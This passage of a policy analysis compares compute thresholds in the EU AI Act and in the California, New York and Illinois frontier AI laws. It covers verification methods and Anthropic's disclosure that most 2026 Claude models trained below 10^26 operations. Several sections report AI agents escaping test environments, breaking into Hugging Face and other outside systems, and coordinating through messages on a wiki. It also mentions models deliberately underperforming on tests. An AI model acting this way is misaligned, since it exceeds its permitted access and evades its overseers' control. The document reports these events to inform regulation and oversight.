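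Under the one-third test, a model can exceed the threshold without any company having to notify the Commission. If one company trains a model with 9.4 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.14 × 10^25. The first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added only 21% of the first company's compute, too little to become the model's provider. Erben and colleagues would have required a notification once the combined total was reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. The Commission's test is only indicative, and the Commission can still designate such a model, but it would first have to find out about the model.

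### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line. In the year before the enforcement powers applied, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It still regards these as its first tool, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The document mentions information received from developers but does not give the number of notifications.

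The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, left the procedure intact. The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Article 52, and the threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25. The law firm CMS (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as generally unchanged. The package postponed the separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, most of them to December 2027, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports.

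Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

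Mondaq's description does not mention any check on compute figures. Most visible enforcement has concerned the duties that follow classification, especially incident reporting. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had also been using a German wiki to store results and leave one another messages. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report after the wiki case came to light, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

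The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, which involved the software platform RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Even so, an incident report gives the Commission information it could not get from a count of operations.

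The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Soares reported in July that 34 of its 145 employees worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, so it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it.

### Checking a declared figure

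Erben and colleagues say a developer could cheat by declaring a run but understating its size, or by keeping the run secret. They think understatement is much easier to check for.

The simplest check is to have the developer report two estimates, one calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens and the other from its hardware. If the developer of the 4.8 × 10^25 model declared only 3.3 trillion of its 20 trillion training tokens, the first estimate would be about 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. But the hardware estimate, based on 20,000 H100 chips running for five weeks at 40% efficiency, would still be 4.8 × 10^25, six times as much.

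That discrepancy would justify questions but might not prove anything. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues give a factor of more than ten as an example of an implausible difference. A careful cheat would also falsify the hardware figures by claiming that the same chips ran for only six days. The Commission could then compare the claim with the electricity used, which should be about six times too high for a six-day run. It can already demand this information, because the Act requires developers to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption.

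Erben and colleagues consider this kind of cross-checking highly feasible. But the developer supplies all the numbers, so a consistent set of false ones could pass.

Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, since they already record their customers' usage for billing. Their records would show how many chips a developer had rented, how those chips were connected and for how long. This gives only an upper limit on the size of a run, because the developer may have used some of the time for other work. At full theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s could perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in five weeks. Such a record could not prove that the developer had crossed 10^25, but one with a maximum below 10^25 could rule that out, provided the developer had not also used a second cloud company.

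Checking a declared figure is fairly easy technically but harder legally. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments to cooperate or companies to volunteer their records. The evidence is also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could prove compliance by asking their cloud companies for records, which the cloud companies would not be legally required to provide.

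### Finding an undeclared run

When a developer doesn't declare a training run, officials have no figure to check and may not know which company to ask. Erben and colleagues examine this problem for the EU, which aims to catch developers that put a model on the European market without notifying the regulator. The regulator has a large advantage in these cases because it can start from a product that people are using.

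One way for officials to check a declared figure is to estimate from the model's test scores how much compute its training probably took. A model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest merits a closer look. But a developer with better methods would get the same result honestly, and a developer could also make its model do worse in the tests on purpose. Unexpectedly high scores are a reason to ask for documents, but the Commission would need those documents or some other evidence before it could accuse anyone of under-declaring.

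Regulators could also look for the hardware. They could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. They could also map large compute clusters from public statements, chip sales or compulsory reports of the kind Biden's order required. As a last resort, they could use satellite images and energy monitoring to look for undeclared clusters. The search is easier because few organisations own clusters of the necessary size and the clusters are concentrated in a few places.

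However, knowing who owns the chips does not reveal how they are being used. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's public announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. A single run using all of them at 40% efficiency would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in about ten hours. A regulator could tell from a perfect map of clusters that Meta was able to do this, but not whether it had.

A large run needs many employees to plan it, build the software and keep the machines working, and any of them might report a breach of the Act. EU law already protects people who do, and the AI Office has launched a confidential tool for them. Whistleblowing is one of the few methods that work equally well for false declarations and secret runs, and it does not require access to the hardware. It works less well where EU protection does not apply, which includes most of the places where companies train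 the largest models.

Under the most thorough proposal, chips would record what they compute, inspectors would read the logs, and governments would track the chips from the factory onwards. This could expose both kinds of cheating. The technology was not available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, and deploying it would have required cooperation among governments, chip makers and cloud companies around the world. They conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

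### What a cap would require

The EU can run its notification rule with little ability to find secret training runs, because the developers it mainly cares about want to sell their models in Europe, and a company cannot sell a leading model to millions of people in secret. Once the model is on sale, the AI Office can demand documents, test the model and impose the duties retrospectively. A developer that declares its model honestly has to do some safety work but keeps the model, so it would gain fairly little by lying. If one developer lies anyway, the Commission loses early warning about that model, but the other companies' filings remain just as useful.

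Under a cap, a developer that truthfully declares an oversized run admits an offence. It would therefore have a strong reason to declare nothing, which would leave officials with no figures to compare. It might also keep the model for internal research, or sell only a smaller model distilled from it, and officials would then find little evidence of the original run on the market. A reporting rule meant to cover purely internal models would have the same problem.

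Late discovery also does more harm under a cap. Under a reporting threshold, a regulator that learns of an undeclared model six months late can still require tests and safeguards. But if a cap is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing at all, a fine six months later does not achieve that. A single secret run could also put companies that obey the cap behind, since they gave up larger models on the understanding that their rivals would do the same. They would therefore want evidence that nobody else is training above the limit, which checking the declared runs cannot provide.

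Under a cap, even declared runs would need tighter measurement. The EU's 30% error margin does little harm when the consequence of crossing the threshold is a filing and the Commission can designate a model above or below it. With a cap at 10^25 operations and the same margin, a developer could honestly report an estimate just below the limit for a run that used up to 1.3 × 10^25. A legislature could require more precise accounting or set the legal limit lower to leave room for error, but a lower limit would prohibit some runs that were below the intended maximum.

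A cap can have some effect even if detection is uncertain. A listed company with thousands of employees might obey despite having only a modest chance of getting caught, because the penalties and the damage to its reputation could be severe. Those risks would be less of a deterrent to a secret government project.

The difficulty also depends on how high the cap is. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 operations in a month, is hard to hide. The lowest cap that *How to Catch a GPU* compares is 10^24 operations, which a developer can reach in a month with only about 500 H100s.

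## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: what regulators are told

A developer that notifies the European Commission of a large model must state the model's training compute. California, New York and Illinois also use training compute to decide which companies their AI laws cover, but they do not require those companies to disclose the figure. Officials there mostly receive information about safety procedures and serious accidents.

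California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of the Illinois law's duties begin a year later. New York's legislators replaced much of their original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's law follows the same template.

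### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material changes. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

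Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a smaller developer that ignored these duties would not face the main fines, because the clauses that set them cover only large frontier developers.

The developer of the 4.8 × 10^25 model in the earlier examples must notify the European Commission, but none of the three states requires it to report anything about that model. Illinois encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The 10^26 threshold has already left one incident out of scope. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to update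 the definitions.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it covers a foreign company that sells its model there. The Act exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

### What developers publish

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few ways a model could do this, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

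The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. A smaller company's report has to cover little more than the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

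Leading developers were already doing much of what these laws require. The New York legislature acknowledged in the RAISE Act that the major companies had adopted such frameworks voluntarily, though the information they gave was inconsistent. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The main change for these companies is that they can no longer quietly abandon the practice.

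### A company's own rules and a limit set by the state

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework (code as reproduced in Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable, but it still decides what to promise.

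Suppose two developers find that models they are still training can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. One developer's framework commits it to pause training until it has better safeguards, while the other's commits senior staff to review the results and take suitable measures. If both continue training, the developer with the stricter framework breaks the law, but the other probably complies as long as it holds the review and acts on it. A limit set by the state would apply equally to both.

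The stricter company could also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, though it would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could change the rule on 1 March, resume training on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. Customers and journalists would then see the change, which might deter the company, but rivals would also see it and might loosen their own rules.

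A company could write a compute limit into its framework, for example by promising not to start a run above 10^27 operations until its security met a certain standard. The state's attorney general could then enforce something like a cap, though it would apply only to that company, which could lift it by publishing a new framework.

Companies can be fined for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. New York's Act may make vagueness harder to defend, because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while the California and Illinois laws only require a company to describe how it "approaches" each one.

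Enforcing a framework also depends on somebody noticing a breach. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The whistleblower section of the Illinois law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who ran the training cluster might not qualify, though a more general state whistleblower law would still apply.

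Illinois addresses this objection more directly than the other two states. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers in the state to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and must report any significant failure to comply. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must send the redacted copy to the state.

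The audit can show whether a company followed its framework, but it does not have to assess whether the framework was strict enough, so a company with weak rules could pass every year. The company also chooses its auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI labs (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

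### What officials receive in confidence

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. California gives them 15 days, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. On the New York and Illinois forms, they will give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe what happened in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use.

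Few events qualify. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer might therefore have nothing to report at first. The same could be true of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, depending on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI and how the state judged the risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting incidents and that campaigners want a lower one to cover such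 hackings.

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. They are the closest thing in the three laws to an early warning, since they can cover unreleased models. They also help fill the gap in the EU rule for models that a developer does not sell. But officials see only a summary, and its quality depends on how seriously the company looked for problems.

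The public cannot obtain either kind of filing through records requests. California's emergency services office can share incident reports with legislators and the governor, but these copies may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). New York will publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents starting in 2028, and Illinois will do so starting in 2029.

The main differences between the three laws are these:

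| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Filings go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
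| Company disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These fines are small for companies of this size. At Clark's prices, a $1 million fine adds less than 2% to the cost of a run of 10^26 operations. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, which would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Bad publicity and the prospect of stricter laws probably give developers more reason to comply than the state fines do.

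### Notice before training and the disclosure statement

None of the three laws requires a developer to give notice of a particular training run. SB 53 does not require any filing before training starts. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins its first run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, and if its revenue is high enough, it must then have a framework. A new framework might alert officials to a newcomer, but they would get no such signal when a company that already had one began another run.

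New York and Illinois come closer to requiring advance notice. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reads New York's rule as requiring the statement before development begins. The developer must also pay its share of the state's costs of running the scheme.

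The statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and three contact people. It covers everything the company does until the next renewal, unless those details change or the model changes owners. A developer that filed in New York in January 2027 would not have to file again if it started a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in March and another of 10^27 in June.

This is registration of the developer. New York's legislators used the word once, in a clause about which owners a company must list "at the time of registration". Unlike the registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023, this registration does not require a description of each model.

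The New York and Illinois laws give officials no safety test for rejecting a disclosure statement, so the statement is not a licence. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for companies that fail to file in New York, and Illinois set the same amount. Over a year, the penalty would total $365,000, plus any unpaid fees. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will show the public which developers consider themselves covered.

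Officials might be able to ask for more than the items listed in the two laws, because both say that the statement must also contain "all the information required" by the state office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York financial regulator's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The regulator could perhaps use them to require compute totals or notice of planned runs. A company could argue that a statement about its identity and ownership was never meant to cover its research, and no court has yet decided the question.

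### What an official would know about one model

These filings leave out a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a large frontier developer starts a seven-week training run on 1 February 2028, when all three laws fully apply. The run uses 3 × 10^26 operations and finishes in late March. From April to July, the developer's staff use the model to write code and design experiments for its successor. The developer releases the original model on 1 August.

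On 1 February, the three states have the company's published framework, and New York and Illinois also have its disclosure statement. They do not receive notice that the run has begun. During the spring and summer, they may get one or two confidential summaries of the risks of using the model internally. In August, they can read the public transparency report. If the model has deceived the company's staff in a sufficiently dangerous way, or has contributed to serious harm, they should also have an incident report.

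The company never has to tell regulators that the run used 3 × 10^26 operations. They can infer that the figure is above 10^26 because the company treats the model as a frontier model, but it could as easily be 10^27. They also do not learn whether the next run has started, how large it will be, or how much the model has sped up the company's research. An official could therefore know a lot about how the company says it handles danger but very little about how fast its models are improving.

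The federal rule proposed in 2024 would have required the company to tell Commerce about this run in advance, if it had planned the run early enough. The European Commission would receive the run's estimated compute within weeks. The states don't require this information, even though supplying it would take little extra work, since a developer has to estimate its compute anyway to know whether the laws apply. Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish the figure, but the states already accept other filings in confidence.

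### The first year in California

Only California has a reporting record, and little of it is public. In early 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released an official reporting system and offered developers only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. Because the reports are exempt from the public-records law, outsiders cannot count them or see whether a company missed a deadline. SB 53 does not require an anonymised summary of incidents until 2027.

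The incidents that drew the most attention became public in other ways. OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had also escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Neither company was releasing a new model at the time, so the duty to publish a transparency report did not apply, and the incidents probably did not meet the threshold for a confidential report.

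In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would have shifted some of the law's focus to the period before release.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. Jefferson Public Radio describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for them and does not link it to SB 53. The suit is therefore not evidence that the state has enforced the law's duty to file reports or follow a framework.

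*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is supposed to ease that dilemma by relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

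The arrangements for checking are less developed. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" but write that California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list basic choices the state faces in implementing the law, including which companies it should apply to, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident information.

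*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, also treats transparency as the right place to start. Bailey's reason is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing today's safety techniques into a statute, but a weaker one for leaving out compute totals and training plans. If the technology is changing that quickly, officials need current information about where it is going even more.

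### California's recommendations of November 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom accepted SB 53 as a compromise after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's hackings, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider several of these ideas. The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which his office released on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency produced it with the emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped propose the national model registry in 2023.

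According to the governor's announcement in Random Length News, the state should set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent evaluators should test models throughout training, development and deployment. Under the SB 53 approach, companies write their own standards and mostly report on themselves.

Wiblin's podcast commentary *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which strongly supports the proposals, explains how the evaluations would work. The state would license the evaluators and see their findings without redactions. Companies would have to prove compliance, and if they could not, a court could make that proof a condition of further model development. Such an order could stop a company from training, which no penalty in the three existing laws is designed to do.

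Companies would also have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Each company would need a tested plan for shutting down its models. If danger was imminent and the company did not act, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

The recommendation closest to a compute cap concerns the use of AI to do AI research. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they give to AI systems that are developing other AI systems. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The worry is that AI systems might design their successors with little human involvement, making progress too fast for anyone to supervise.

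These reports would show what share of a developer's chips run AI researchers, which officials could not learn from the size of its latest training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them to run AI researchers. Its filing would show 20%, and a rise to 40% over two quarters would warn officials that the company was handing much more of its research to AI.

Limiting the share would work differently from capping training compute. Under a 15% cap, the company would have to move 5,000 chips to other work, but it could still train a model of any size. If it then doubled its stock to 200,000 chips, it could use 30,000 of them for AI researchers, 50% more than before the cap. To slow research in absolute terms, the state would have to lower the percentage as companies grew or limit the number of chips directly.

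The measure also depends on what counts as AI research. Fixing a bug in a training program clearly counts when an AI agent does it, but speeding up software used for both training and customer service is harder to classify. Wiblin warns that drafters will need a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work.

Newsom's office gave two main reasons for going beyond disclosure: companies currently police themselves, and their models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents. The office argued that without strict checks and the authority to act, such incidents could become more frequent, and people could lose track of AI development and lose control of it. Under the present law, an official who learns from a report that a model is out of control cannot order the company to shut it down.

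This argument is strongest for independent testing and emergency powers, because the incidents showed that companies could not always contain their models. The incidents are weaker evidence for a cap on research compute, since containment can fail at any pace of development. The case for that cap depends more on a prediction that automated research will soon move too fast for humans to supervise. Quarterly compute figures would help test that prediction, so legislators have a reason to require the reports even if they reject the cap.

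The recommendations are not law, and the state legislature does not return until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on them, but Wiblin notes that he did not mention the cap on AI research in his statement of support. There are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth, and companies might challenge the new powers on grounds of free speech, due process or the state's reach beyond its borders. Congress could also override state rules.

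By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If Becerra called a special session, a simple majority would be enough, but the law would not take effect until about three months after the session ended.

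## Which developers a threshold reaches: the Claude models trained below 10^26

In an analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly described the law as targeting developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". The law identifies these developers by training compute, which works only if the most powerful models also take the most compute to train. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own most powerful models are often not the ones that took the most compute.

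Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They include some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same statement that day and explained what it meant for regulation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that he thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms.

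Anthropic had earlier told a writer, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Clark's prices, $30 million buys roughly 3 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 operations, depending on how much of the money is spent on failed attempts. Anthropic also said at the time that future models would be much bigger. Some probably are, but most of the 2026 models still fell below the states' threshold.

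### What the disclosure leaves out

Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a total for any model or said which models were above the threshold. "Most" leaves room for the largest ones to exceed it. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable and Mythos used more than 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5, the next model down, probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. He had earlier guessed that the first training run of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, and he now considers a figure about four times lower. Nesov follows these numbers closely, so a correction that large suggests that outsiders knew little about them.

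The counting method is also only partly public. According to the same thread, McCandlish later clarified that the figure covers the training stages after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. That rules out the most obvious way the figure could have been misleading, but three other questions remain open.

Generating synthetic data can take enough compute to affect whether a developer reaches 10^26 operations. If a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 25 trillion tokens of training material, that takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 operations. A developer whose training runs used 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed 10^26 only if this compute were counted. The European Commission would count it if the data was not publicly available, but SB 53's text does not mention generating data.

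Distillation raises a similar problem. If Anthropic trained some of its smaller models to imitate a larger one, their training-compute totals may leave out most of the computation that produced their capabilities.

Third, the laws count all operations the same regardless of arithmetic precision, though an H100 takes about twice as long to do a 16-bit operation as an 8-bit one. The cluster of 50,000 H100s that reaches 10^26 in 29 days using 8-bit arithmetic would reach only 5 × 10^25 in the same time using 16-bit. Nobody can calculate the number of chips or the cost from "under 10^26" without knowing which precision Anthropic used.

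There are still reasons to believe the disclosure. McCandlish acknowledged that it gave competitors useful information, and he used it to argue for a rule that would regulate more of Anthropic's models. But it also makes Anthropic look good, since it implies that the company gets more out of each chip than its rivals do. McCandlish said he believed this but could not see the rivals' data.

California would not have learned any of this from SB 53 filings, though the European Commission should already have had confidential estimates for the models above 10^25.

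### Covered companies with uncovered models

If Nesov is right about Fable, that model alone makes Anthropic a frontier developer under the state laws. Its revenue then makes it a large frontier developer, with the full set of duties.

But much of what the laws require concerns the company's frontier models, those above 10^26. When Anthropic releases a smaller Claude model, California does not require a transparency report, and the framework doesn't have to cover the model. If the model escapes from a test, the escape cannot count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, however serious it is. Anthropic publishes safety reports for its smaller models anyway, though it could stop without breaking state law. Kaplan cites results from the reports for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the company's cheaper models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

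A company whose models all stay below 10^26 has no duties under the three laws. DeepSeek appears to be in that position. An American company that trained only one model, using 8 × 10^25 operations, would also have no duties, even if it matched Anthropic's efficiency and its model was as good as some that advanced the frontier in 2026.

An incident can go unreported when the law covers the company but not the model, as the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer, but the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

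Under the law, a reportable incident must involve a frontier model and be serious enough, and "reporting threshold" could refer to either test. McCandlish attributes the gap to the first test, saying, according to IT之家, that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside the law's scope. The intrusion might also have failed the second test. If so, a lower compute threshold would not have made it reportable unless the legislature had also widened the definition of an incident.

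Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill defined a safety incident more broadly and did not require that anyone be hurt. But it applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so it would also have excluded the models below SB 53's compute threshold, and perhaps a few more.

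### How efficiency moves a capability below the threshold

The disclosure matters more because it reflects a wider trend in algorithmic efficiency, not just one company's temporary lead. As methods improve, a given level of ability takes less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C / g^t after t years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put the results of many tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It estimated that g is about six, so a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. At Clark's prices, the training run's cost would fall from about $69 million to $12 million and then to $1.9 million.

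The estimate is uncertain. An earlier study by Ho and other co-authors, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold yearly gain, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and the newer estimate is above that range. But the two studies measured different things. Text prediction depends mostly on pre-training, while scores on the newer study's tests also improve with later training.

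The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a threshold keeps its meaning. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
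| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the true value of g may be towards the bottom of the table. To measure efficiency, researchers need to know how much compute past models used, and they partly have to guess when developers keep the figure secret. If they overestimate a strong recent model's compute by a factor of four, they will attribute its success to compute when it came from better methods. Overestimates for one company's models are not enough to recalculate g, but correcting them would move it down the table.

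Efficiency may also improve faster as AI systems take on more of the research. McCandlish expects progress could speed up for this reason even if training runs grow little. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reproduces a comment from a METR employee, speaking personally, who said that compute efficiency gains appear to make up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

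Under a filing rule, officials therefore gradually stop receiving reports on capable models. The consequence is worse for a cap, because one set at 10^26 operations throughout 2026 would have allowed most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. It might still have blocked the very largest models, and developers might have worked even harder on efficiency, having no other way to improve. At a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, a model trained at the cap after two years would be as good as one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start.

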